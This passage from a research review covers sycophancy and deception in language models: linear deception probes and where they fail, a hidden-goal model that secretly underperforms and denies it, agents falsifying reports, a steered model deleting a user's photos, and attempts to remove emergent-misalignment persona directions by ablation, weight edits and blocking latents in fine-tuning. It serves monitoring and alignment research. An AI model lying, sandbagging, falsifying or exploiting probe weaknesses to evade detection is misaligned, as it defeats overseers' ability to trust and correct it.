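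They trained linear probes on these activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The usual measure of its accuracy is AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
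|---|---|---|
| Probe trained and tested on facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Trained on facts, tested on opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained and tested on opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Trained on opinions, tested on facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |

Gemma uses nearly the same direction for opinion and factual sycophancy, while Llama uses two different ones. Steering results match the probe results. In Gemma, each vector worked about as well on the other subtype as on its own. In Llama, the opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, and the factual vector changed it by 19.

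The difference matters for reducing sycophancy. On Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% with one combined vector, and to 9% and 7% with two separately scaled vectors. Two adjustable vectors will usually do at least as well as one, so the small gain on factual sycophancy is weak evidence for separate features, but the halving of opinion sycophancy is stronger evidence. The number of sycophancy features may therefore depend on the model and its training, which no study of one model can settle.

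These experiments cover only part of what people mean by sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) adopts a typology that distinguishes between going along with a user's factual errors, their judgments, and their emotions. A model that doesn't give in on facts or opinions might still tell a user that their anger at a friend is entirely justified.

Evidence also suggests that a general character trait controls sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that steering with vectors for critical roles achieved 68% to 98% of the effect of a vector built specifically for sycophancy. A skeptical persona can apparently reduce sycophancy without training on sycophantic examples. Yet the role vectors were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, with similarities below 0.17 in absolute value.

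Two directions can thus have the same effect even if they look unrelated, perhaps because later layers combine them. Low cosine similarity alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, and steering results like those of Vennemeyer and colleagues deserve more weight. The sign of the effect also differed between models. Steering toward two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, while steering away from them reduced it in Qwen.

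### Four causes of a false statement

Deception poses a problem that mostly doesn't arise with sycophancy, because the same false sentence can have very different causes. For example, a dealer's chatbot might tell a customer that a used car has never been in an accident when it has.

- **Error.** The chatbot's records omit the accident. The statement is false, but the chatbot isn't deceiving anyone.
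- **Habit.** The chatbot says false things about cars, recipes and train times alike, whether or not it gains anything. This is a disposition in the ordinary sense.
- **Role.** The customer asked it to play a crooked dealer, for practice at spotting one.
- **Plan.** The chatbot has a sales target and works out that the truth would lose the sale.

In the selector formula, a habit of lying is a setting of the character variable c, and role-play changes c for one conversation. Both are natural candidates for ablation, since the model's activations should differ from an honest model's on many prompts. A planned lie could instead come mostly from the model's capabilities K, with the chatbot reasoning about what the customer will believe, comparing the outcomes, and picking the sentence that serves its target.

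A chatbot with the goal of selling cars may answer honestly whenever honesty serves that goal as well as lying would. Researchers who averaged its activations over ordinary questions might find nothing to distinguish it from an honest chatbot. The goal persists between conversations, but wanting to sell cars isn't a deceptive trait. Ablating a direction for lying might block false statements, but the goal and the planning would remain, so the chatbot could still change the subject or mention only a car's good points.

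The argument has a limit, because a model telling a planned lie probably has to represent both what is true and that it is about to say something else. If every planned lie depended on the same representation of this kind, deleting it could stop them all, even without a standing trait. Work on deception probes offers some evidence on whether such a shared representation exists.

### What deception probes detect

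*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests an influential probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built in 2025. The training data pairs each simple fact with two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. After each prompt, the model reads the same beginning of a sentence, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learns to tell from the activations which prompt the model was given. Because the training leaves out the last five tokens of each sentence, the probe can't learn to recognize false endings.

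In the original tests, the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. Their probe scored 0.984 when the model was instructed to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On one dataset that pressures models to contradict facts they know, it scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

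Changing the training prompts made a large difference. Natarajan and colleagues wrote pairs of honest and dishonest prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and partial truth. Across the ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 for the original method, 0.721 for the best single probe, and 0.797 for the best specialized probe for each dataset. The last figure is too high because the researchers chose each specialized probe by its results on the test data. When they chose it on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Specialization therefore helps, but less than the averages suggest.

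The scores of the 16 specialized probes fell into four groups. One included evasion, exaggeration and white lies, another contained concealment, bluffing and overt lies, and a third contained only counterfeiting. This looks more like a few related kinds of deceptive intent than a single feature for lying.

In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, a system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe built with the original recipe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies correctly classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may respond when a model departs from what its role requires.

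### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated role-play directly. They had three models adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth, and paired their answers with the default Assistant's correct ones. They count a role-played falsehood as a lie whenever it contradicts what the default Assistant consistently says, because a user can be misled either way. A company that wanted to catch only strategic deception would count the same detection as a false alarm.

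The researchers retested eight earlier probes, including several by Goldowsky-Dill's team. Most did fairly well on Llama 3.3 70B when the true answers came from the ordinary Assistant and the false ones from the personas. But a probe could do this by detecting the persona's system prompt. To rule that out, they put both answers after the same persona prompt. In a separate test of obedience, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it.

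| Probe's training data | AUROC, different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Asking the model "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores far below 0.5 on the obedience test mean that the probes rated more obedient answers as more truthful. Truthfulness and obedience occur together in ordinary training data, since developers train models to be honest and an honest answer is usually also obedient.

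The new probe avoids this by training on both simple facts and cases where the system prompt orders the wrong answer. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, but its 0.976 on the personas is more informative. While Llama speaks as a flat-earther, its activations still contain enough information to identify the answer the Assistant would give. This fits the selector hypothesis, in which the model's knowledge stays the same when the character changes. However, the dataset contains only short answers to questions the model reliably gets right, and von Klinski and colleagues expect further confounders. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all their confounder tests but 0.171 with the same persona prompt.

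### Probes on agents and production models

A probe with a high AUROC may still be of limited use as an alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents that use tools under pressure. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the alarm threshold was set so that 2% of neutral turns triggered it, and only 18.9% when the threshold was set for 1%.

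Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs involve falsification, and treat each run as one turn. At the 2% setting, the probe would catch about 57 of them and raise about 2,000 false alarms. At the 1% setting, it would catch about 19 and raise about 1,000. The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the detections, so reviewers would have to check more flagged runs to find each real case.

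The AgentDecept probe also read the activations of a different model from the one that acted. The researchers replayed runs by Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed GLM. The result shows that a model can recognize falsification in a record it reads, but it can't show what was happening inside Gemini or whether Gemini planned to deceive.

Models trained to pursue a hidden goal come closer to planned lying, because they may deny the goal when asked. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a test of one such model, which secretly underperforms in mathematics. A probe's AUROC for the model's denials rose from 63% to 93% when the previous turn contained an example of the hidden behavior. The signal may therefore depend on whether the behavior has just come up in the conversation, which would be expected if no constant trait underlies the lie. But the probe might also be responding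 to the deliberately bad mathematics in the previous turn.

Marks and colleagues report that during audits before release, Anthropic builds and monitors activation probes for traits such as deception and awareness of being tested. They cite the Claude 4.5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model. The practice is evidence that Anthropic finds the probes worth running, but Marks and colleagues give no detection rates, so it is unclear how many lies the probes would miss.

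### Comparing sycophancy, malice and deception

Few studies compare these behaviors in the same model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extracted directions for seven traits in each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. Directions for desirable traits had positive cosine similarities with one another, as did directions for undesirable ones. Similarities between the two groups ranged from −0.20 to −0.45. The traits therefore overlap, but far too little to be a single direction.

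Nghiem and colleagues then tracked how models moved along these seven directions when fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, or harmless mathematics. One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation among the runs. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. The researchers do not name sycophancy or honesty among the main contributors to this axis.

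This dominant axis does not appear to be the single selector, because harmless training also moved some models along it. In Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics shifted the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Two Llama runs that had moved equally far along the axis gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time. All seven directions together distinguished the two runs, so the remaining dimensions carry information about behavior.

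The best evidence for a feature shared by malice and sycophancy comes from Dupre la Tour and Mossing. They applied their attribution method to the model trained on bad health data and to another model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For the second model, they compared 148 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. The same latent ranked first for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested.

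The latent is associated with words like "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and it is most active on heated political argument. Steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It seems to represent a manner of writing more than a moral character. A writer who exaggerates everything may both threaten people and tell a user that their grievance is entirely justified, so this latent could contribute to threats and sycophancy without representing bad intent in general. It probably has little to do with quiet agreement, such as accepting a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5.

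Evidence that malice and deception can occur separately is more limited. One sign is that the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o did not make the model bluff about missing tools. Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, tested a related separation in Llama 3.3 70B. They steered the model with three SAE latents related to manipulation and control, disregard for social expectations, and acting without consequences. They found these latents by comparing the model's activations when it answered personality questionnaires as a manipulative character and as a kind one.

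Steering raised the model's average score on 12 everyday scenarios from 1.38 to 2.15, on a scale from 1 (decent) to 5 (callous). The model became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for personal advantage and to claim credit for a team's work. Two items on deception, letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a defect from a car buyer, stayed at 1. Steering also didn't change the model's choices in a separate game where it could mislead another player about which option paid more.

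Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on different mechanisms. The game is weak evidence for this because neither steering nor an explicit instruction to be Machiavellian changed the model's choices, so it can't distinguish the two interventions. The two deception scenario items are better evidence because they responded to the same instruction but not to steering. Under the instruction, the 12 items averaged 4.83, only two points in total below the maximum, so both deception items must have risen to at least 3.

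Some of the results that Berg and Lulla count under other headings involve deceiving someone by silence. Steering made the model more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue, raising the score from 2.0 to 3.6. In moral dilemmas, it made the model accept hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The experiment may therefore have separated active lying from other selfish acts, but not silent deception.

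*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It compares making something up with leaving something out, and lying on instruction with lying unprompted. It reports that the directions that detect deception can differ from those that control it. So even if a probe detects lies accurately, ablating its direction may not stop the model from lying.

### One selector, one per trait, or finer concepts

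Steering toward praise did not increase false agreement, and steering toward exploitation did not increase lying, which is evidence against a single selector for all these behaviors. The evidence also does not fit one selector per trait. Llama has separate directions for giving in on facts and on opinions, deception probes fall into several groups, and the provocative latent affects two traits at once.

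The evidence best fits the view that persona vectors combine finer concepts. Marks and colleagues mention that an "evil" persona vector decomposes into SAE latents for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. The mixture can also change during training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted text generated with the evil persona vector by motive, such as harming as a means to an end, for an ideal, or for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pre-training. In text generated with the sycophantic vector, indirect flattery declined throughout pre-training. A vector with the same label can therefore represent somewhat different characters at different points in training.

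A weakness of this account is that some combination of concepts can be found to fit almost any result. It becomes testable when it makes a prediction in advance. For example, if sycophantic agreement combines agreement and untruth, then a truth direction extracted from plain statements, with no user present, should account for much of the difference between sycophantic and genuine agreement.

The steering results also don't rule out a common upstream cause. A variable in earlier layers, or a change to the weights, might control praise, agreement and lying together, even though researchers can steer each one separately. Researchers could test for such a cause by training a model only to flatter, then measuring its malice and planned lies. Su and colleagues found that sycophancy spreads across subjects, but a general selector would also require training in one trait to affect others.

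## Removing a persona direction from a trained model

Steering shows that adding a persona direction can be enough to cause misbehavior. To repair a misaligned model, a developer needs the opposite effect, where deleting the direction stops misbehavior that fine-tuning has already caused. Researchers have deleted directions either from the activations while the model answers or from the weights.

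### Ablation while the model runs

Drake and Eberstadt tested run-time ablation on Qwen2.5-32B after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The same model gave almost no misaligned answers after full fine-tuning on insecure code, so that version was unsuitable for this test. They computed the persona direction from the misaligned model's own answers and sampled 800 answers per condition. Ablating the direction in the band of layers where the effect peaked cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%, and the answers were about equally coherent.

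Ablating the persona direction at every layer lowered the rate further, to 3.1%. It also made the answers less coherent, so part of the extra drop may come from damage to the model.

LoRA training on risky financial advice gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct a misalignment rate of 27.7%. Nadaf then ablated a persona subspace from the trained model. The subspace had up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and came from the model before fine-tuning. Ablating it removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval of 16.6% to 51.9%, while ablating a random subspace increased misalignment by 1.6%.

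In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model they had trained on bad medical advice. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%.

| Model and training data | Source of the direction | Layers ablated | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, bad medical advice | The misaligned model's own answers | Peak band | 21.4% | 9.8% | 54% |
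| Same | Same | All | 21.4% | 3.1% | 86% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, bad medical advice | The misaligned model's own answers | Layer 32 | 4.48% | 1.30% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, risky financial advice | Instructions given to the model before fine-tuning | 18, 24 and 30 | 27.7% | about 18% | 36% |

Most of the shares in the last column, and the 18%, are calculated from the published figures. The rates come from different questions and judges, so only the shares are roughly comparable.

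In all three experiments, removing the direction reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. The differences in the size of the reduction are less certain than they look. Even if the 800 answers per condition were independent, the 54% would have an interval of about 41% to 64%, which overlaps Nadaf's. The true interval is wider because the answers come from only eight questions.

### Why the effect varies in size

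One likely reason is the number of layers ablated, since later layers can restore what an ablation deletes. Nadaf ablated three of 48 layers, the last of which was layer 30, so well over a dozen later layers could write along the deleted directions again.

The source of the direction may matter more. Drake and Eberstadt, like Li and colleagues, computed it from the misaligned model's answers, so it reflects whatever fine-tuning did to that model. Nadaf used a model without that fine-tuning and computed the direction while the model read text paired with a description of a reckless or a careful writer. If fine-tuning produces something other than the character in those descriptions, ablating Nadaf's directions will not remove the part that differs.

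Li and colleagues trained four models on insecure code, then scored the harmfulness of their answers to ordinary user prompts. Answers were more harmful when the prompt's activation in the original model was closer to the average activation of the training prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.745, compared with −0.082 when the same four models were told to be evil instead of fine-tuned. An instruction to be evil seems to affect most prompts regardless of their distance from the training data, whereas fine-tuning most affects prompts close to that data.

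The average combines very different results, though. With the instruction, the correlation was −0.663 in Olmo and +0.693 in Gemma, so the instructed Olmo model behaved much like the fine-tuned one. The scores are also noisy, since the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6.

Another possible reason is that misalignment doesn't depend on a single direction. Drake and Eberstadt split the weight change from the medical fine-tuning into components ordered by size and restored them a few at a time. Misalignment rose steadily as they restored more components and approached its full level only after they had restored many. An effect spread over that many components is unlikely to depend entirely on one direction in the activations.

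Nadaf also tested a model whose misalignment came only from a single steering direction. With the persona subspace ablated at run time, the model gave no misaligned answers out of 2,800. This result is nearly guaranteed if the steering direction lay inside the subspace, but it does show that the ablation works when the misalignment has only one route. The 64% of misalignment that survived in the fine-tuned model therefore either used other routes or returned in layers that the ablation didn't cover. Nadaf's measurement can't distinguish these explanations.

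### Ablating one model's direction from another

If all misaligned models shared one persona direction, a developer could extract it once and use it to repair any of them. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that models trained on different bad data end up with nearly the same direction. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities in that study were mostly above 0.8.

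Such similarity would make ablation transfer fairly well. Let d be a misaligned model's own direction and d′ another model's, both of length one, with cosine similarity c. Ablating d′ from d leaves

d − c·d′, with squared length 1 − c²

At c = 0.8, this removes 64% of the squared length of d. At c = 0.27, Drake and Eberstadt's corrected similarity between the insecure code and medical directions, it removes 7%.

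Li and colleagues suspected that the high similarity came from the data, because the three datasets behind it all consist of people asking for advice and getting bad advice. They computed directions for models trained on a wider range of data:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
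| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The aesthetic data consists of harmless statements of taste, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The medical direction is closer to the aesthetic direction than to the direction from the same medical advice written as code. Much of what the directions share may therefore be the chat-answer format rather than malice.

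Both direct tests of transfer from code failed. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the insecure code direction from their medical model, the misalignment remained. Li and colleagues did the same with Olmo, and the misalignment rate rose from 4.48% to 15.28%.

The formula doesn't predict this rise. The code and medical directions have a similarity of −0.04, so ablating the code direction removes less than 0.2% of the medical direction's squared length and should hardly have changed the rate. The ablation must have removed something else that was suppressing misalignment.

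One possible explanation is that ablation sets the component along d′ to zero, which may not be its normal value. Suppose well-behaved answers usually have h·d′ = −2 and misaligned ones have +2. Ablating d′ then moves a well-behaved answer to 0, halfway to the misaligned value, which has the same effect as steering it by +2. Replacing the component with its average on normal text instead of zero would avoid this. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their comparison does not include ablating a random direction, which would show how much an arbitrary ablation changes the rate.

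A persona direction seems to transfer between models trained on similar kinds of text, but applying it to a model trained on a different kind can backfire. So a developer who doesn't know what corrupted a model can't assume that a stored persona direction will repair it.

### Three edits to the weights

Run-time ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with access to them can run the model without it. Nadaf therefore tried three ways of removing the persona from the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

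Each layer of the model has two matrices that write into the residual stream. One is the last matrix in the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and the other is the last matrix in the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Every edit replaces W with W − UUᵀW, where W is either one of these matrices or a fine-tune's change to it. The edits differ in which directions U contains and which matrices they change.

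Nadaf measured the margin M between the log-probabilities of fixed misaligned and aligned answers. M falls as the aligned answers become more likely relative to the misaligned ones. Nadaf did not have a judge score any new answers.

**Separating the disposition from the ability.** Nadaf tried to delete a model's tendency toward malice but keep its ability to write a villain. The direction for the tendency came from contrasting descriptions of a misaligned and an aligned assistant. For the ability, Nadaf kept the assistant helpful and contrasted quoting a villain with quoting a neutral character. At each of the three layers, at least 98.6% of the tendency's direction remained after the ability's directions were removed from it, so the two looked almost entirely separate.

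Nadaf then deleted the remainder from the six writing matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model before any bad training. A selective edit would lower the margin for misaligned answers more than the margin for depicting bad characters. The first fell by 0.233 and the second by 0.460. The difference was −0.227, with an interval from −0.838 to 0.347, so there was no sign of selective removal.

The result doesn't rule out a small selective effect. The 195 test items for misalignment come from only 75 prompts, and the 120 items for depicting characters from 24. When Nadaf counted prompts instead of items, the interval became too wide to exclude an effect large enough to matter.

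**Subtracting the persona from the weight change.** This edit used the three misaligned models, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, whose activation shifts Nadaf had compared. Nadaf split each model's LoRA addition, s·BA, into two parts:

persona part = UUᵀ(s·BA)

remainder = s·BA − UUᵀ(s·BA)

Here U holds the twelve persona directions from the three layers. Nadaf deleted the persona part and kept the remainder.

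The persona part was about 0.3% of the weight change. If that share refers to squared size, twelve random directions out of 5,120 would hold about 0.23%, so fine-tuning changed the weights along the persona directions hardly more than expected by chance. Deleting the persona part made no useful difference. The margin for misaligned answers did not clearly fall more than the margin for the narrow task in any of the three models, and where the deletion had a detectable effect, it hurt the narrow task more.

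Each of the three fine-tunes had raised the margin by about 30 nats, so there was a lot of misalignment to remove. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The control was imperfect, because deleting a random part of the same size also moved the margin in two of the three models.

For the last edit, Nadaf again started from the model before any bad training and removed all twelve persona directions from the six writing matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30. The edit deleted well under 1% of those matrices by size. Nadaf did not publish a comparison of how well the model predicts ordinary text before and after the edit, so we can rule out only gross damage. The injection test measures whether the edit had any effect.

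### The injection test step by step

The test checks whether steering brings the misbehavior back as easily as before the edit:

1. Record the edited model's margin M on 75 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers with nothing added. This is the model's baseline. Do the same for an unedited copy.
2. Add the leading persona direction at layers 18, 24 and 30 with doses of 0.075, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30. Nadaf stopped at 0.30 to keep the text coherent.
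3. Find the onset, which is the smallest dose at which the average margin is at least 4 nats above that model's own baseline. A rise of 4 nats makes the misaligned answer about 55 times more likely relative to the aligned one.
4. Fit a straight line to the rise in each model's margin as the dose increases, and compare the slopes.
5. Extract the persona direction afresh from the edited model. Check that it is stronger than noise and that it raises the margin of the unedited model.
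6. Repeat the injections with the fresh direction, and with a random one as a control.

Comparing each model with its own baseline matters because the edit can change the starting point, and a fixed threshold would then require a larger shift in one model than in the other. Nadaf first used a fixed threshold, the point where the two answers are equally likely, but no model reached it at any dose. Nadaf switched to a relative threshold only after that failure, which is a reason to give more weight to the slopes, since the switch didn't affect them.

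Removal would mean a later onset and a flatter slope. Nadaf found neither:

| Model | Direction added | Rise in margin per unit of dose | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Original persona direction | 62.9 | 0.15 |
| Unedited | Direction extracted from the edited model | 63.2 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Original persona direction | 76.4 | 0.15 |
| Edited | Direction extracted from the edited model | 76.1 | 0.15 |
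| Edited | Random direction | 1.1 | Not reached |

At the largest dose, the fitted rise is about 19 nats for the unedited model and 23 for the edited one. The slope ratio was 1.21 (interval 1.12 to 1.37), so the edited model was, if anything, slightly easier to corrupt. The onsets are a coarser measure because the doses were 0.075 apart. If one model started to respond at 0.08 and the other at 0.14, both would show an onset of 0.15.

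Step 5 checks whether the character had moved to a new direction. Nadaf found that about 97% of the fresh direction lay inside the space that the edit had cleared, compared with less than 0.1% expected by chance, so the character had not moved.

A persona direction can survive the edit because the edit changed only six of the model's 96 writing matrices. The matrices in the other 45 layers could still write along the persona directions, and those before layer 30 could affect Nadaf's measurement. Nadaf didn't train the model after editing it, so further training can't explain why the direction survived.

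### Limits of the injection test

The injection test is biased against this kind of edit. Clearing the writing matrices stops them from producing the persona direction, but the injection adds that direction to the stream directly. The edit doesn't change the parts of later layers that read the stream, so they should respond to the injected direction much as before. An equal onset is therefore expected even if the edit worked perfectly and the model can no longer produce the direction by itself. One possible cause of the slightly steeper slope is that the matrices wrote against the injected vector before they were cleared.

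A developer might still be satisfied with a model that could misbehave only if someone tampered with its activations. For that developer, the fresh extraction in step 5 is the more relevant evidence, because it shows that the edited model still produces the persona direction when it reads a description of a misaligned assistant. But the 97% measures only where the fresh direction points, so the edit might have weakened the signal considerably. Comparing the signal's strength before and after the edit would settle this.

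The injection test is therefore a better check on edits that change how the model reads the direction. For edits that change how the model writes it, passing the test would be strong evidence of removal, but failing would be only weak evidence that the edit didn't work.

### Ablation when there is nothing to remove

Nadaf applied both the separability edit and the injection-test edit to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. At that point the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, so neither edit could have reduced its misalignment rate.

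In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) studied a different trait, pain. They extracted a direction from 25 open models that separates descriptions of pain from similar text without pain. They then gave a version of Qwen2.5-32B a choice between a button that deletes a user's poems and family photos and one that does nothing. The model chose deletion in 75% of trials when steered along the pain direction, in 13% when steered along random directions, and never without steering.

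The pain direction also becomes active without steering when a user insults or manipulates the model. Tagliabue and colleagues offered the model the same buttons after 140 such conversations, and it chose deletion in none of 560 attempts. Finding no deletions after ablating the direction in these conversations would not show that ablation prevents deletion, because the model never chose deletion without ablation either.

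If the 560 attempts were independent, the true rate would probably be below about 0.5%, and no ablation could lower it by more than that. An ablation experiment therefore needs a model that misbehaves often enough for a drop to be visible.

The margin partly avoids this problem for Nadaf, because a model that never gives a misaligned answer still assigns it some probability, which an edit can lower. However, a lower margin in a healthy model doesn't show that the same edit would repair a corrupted one. Only the subtraction edit was applied to models that were already misaligned.

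### Whether the edits used the wrong directions

All three edits also assume that the directions in which a trait is visible in the activations are the ones to delete from the weights. An invented example shows how this can fail.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and d, and d tracks malice. Fine-tuning changes layer 1 so that it writes (3, 0). Layer 2 then adds 2a to d, and the activation becomes (3, 6). Deleting d from layer 1's output changes nothing, because that coordinate is already 0. Stopping layer 1 from writing to a brings the final d down to 0. Finding the weights to edit therefore requires the gradient of the activation's d coordinate with respect to the weights, which measures how much each weight changes d through all the later layers.

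Nadaf did not do this for any of the three edits, and acknowledges that the persona directions barely overlap the weight directions that produce misalignment. The three failures therefore count as roughly one. Nadaf measured this overlap in an earlier version of the experiment, with no interval and no recorded sample size, so the measurement only weakly supports low overlap as the explanation for the failures. The 0.3% share in the subtraction edit is also consistent with that explanation.

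Nadaf combined the weight changes that fine-tuning made in the three misaligned models into a set of eight directions, called the write core, and found about a hundred times as much of the change there as chance would predict. Eight random directions out of 5,120 would hold about 0.16% of the change, so the write core would hold roughly 16%. Some of this concentration is expected because Nadaf built the core from those same changes.

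Nadaf limited writing into the core during fine-tuning, which reduced the margin for misaligned answers, but never deleted the core from a finished model. The failed edits are therefore evidence only against deleting activation directions from the weights, not against repairing a model by editing its weights. The direct test would be to delete the core from one of the misaligned models and judge its answers. Deleting the core might still fall short on a model like Drake and Eberstadt's, whose misalignment was spread over far more than eight components of the weight change.

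## Blocking persona features during fine-tuning

None of Nadaf's three weight edits deleted the persona. A developer who controls the fine-tuning can act earlier, by restricting how the activations change while the model learns from bad data. The developer lifts the restriction before testing the model, so a low misalignment rate reflects what the weights learned rather than the restriction itself.

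Such experiments also test the selector hypothesis directly. If training on bad financial advice leads a model to give bad advice on other topics because it shifts a character variable, then holding that variable fixed should prevent the spread, though the model might still learn to give bad financial advice.

### Choosing which latents to block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, hold down a small set of SAE latents during training. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained it with LoRA, in the ordinary way, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, and obtained a misaligned model to compare with the original. Their SAE covers layer 20 of the model's 32 and has about 131,000 latents. The search narrows these to 20:

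1. Run both models on the 44 prompts from Wang and colleagues and measure how much each latent's average strength changed. Keep the 250 that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. Steer with each of these at a fixed dose, in two ways. Push the original model the way the latent moved during bad training, and measure how much misalignment this induces. Push the misaligned model the opposite way, and measure how much misalignment this repairs. Add the two effects and keep the best 40 latents from each group.
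3. For each remaining latent, find the largest dose that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Among the latents that can both induce and repair misalignment at that dose, keep the 20 that repair the most.

The repair test matters because many directions can make a healthy model misbehave without contributing to a particular model's misbehavior. A latent that passes both tests can cause misalignment and also affects the misalignment that training produced. The search selects latents by their effects, not by the text they respond to, so some of the 20 may not represent characters.

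### The one-sided penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then start again from the original model and fine-tune it with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λB

B = average over answer tokens of [ Σ max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² ]

z is a latent's strength in the model being trained, and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. The first sum covers the chosen latents that rose during bad training, and the second covers those that fell. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight.

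Suppose one of the rising latents has a strength of 2 in the frozen copy at some token. It adds 0.25 to the sum if its strength in the trained model is 2.5, but nothing if its strength is 1.5, because a decrease moves away from misalignment. The penalty is therefore zero until training moves a chosen latent toward misalignment, and it doesn't apply to the other latents.

After ordinary training on the financial data, 40% of the model's answers to 29 prompts held out of the search were misaligned. The rate was 21% with λ at 1,000 and 2.8% with λ at 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of the answers were incoherent. Much of this damage seems to come from the later layers. The penalty corrects only layers 1 to 20, so layers 21 to 32 can still adapt to the constrained layers' output. When the researchers froze the later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its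 ordinary level.

The model was supposed to keep giving bad financial advice, so an intervention that simply prevented learning would have failed the test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the 20 latents from the financial model while training on other subjects, including health, law, cars and code with security holes. Across six domains, misalignment fell by up to 95%. At λ = 13,000, the average reduction was 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the rate at which the models gave the bad advice they were trained to give fell by only about 4% in relative terms.

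This transfer contrasts with the failed attempts to ablate a persona direction from insecure code in a medical model. Twenty latents cover many more directions than one vector, so the set may include features that matter for several kinds of data. Blocking also happens before a model's own mixture of features is fixed.

Several controls support the choice of latents:

| Variation | Effect on misalignment |
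|---|---|
| 20 random latents | No reduction |
| The 20 latents that changed most, with no steering test | Partial reduction |
| The chosen 20, with the rising and falling labels shuffled | Much weaker reduction |
| A similar search and penalty at the last layer | Much weaker reduction |

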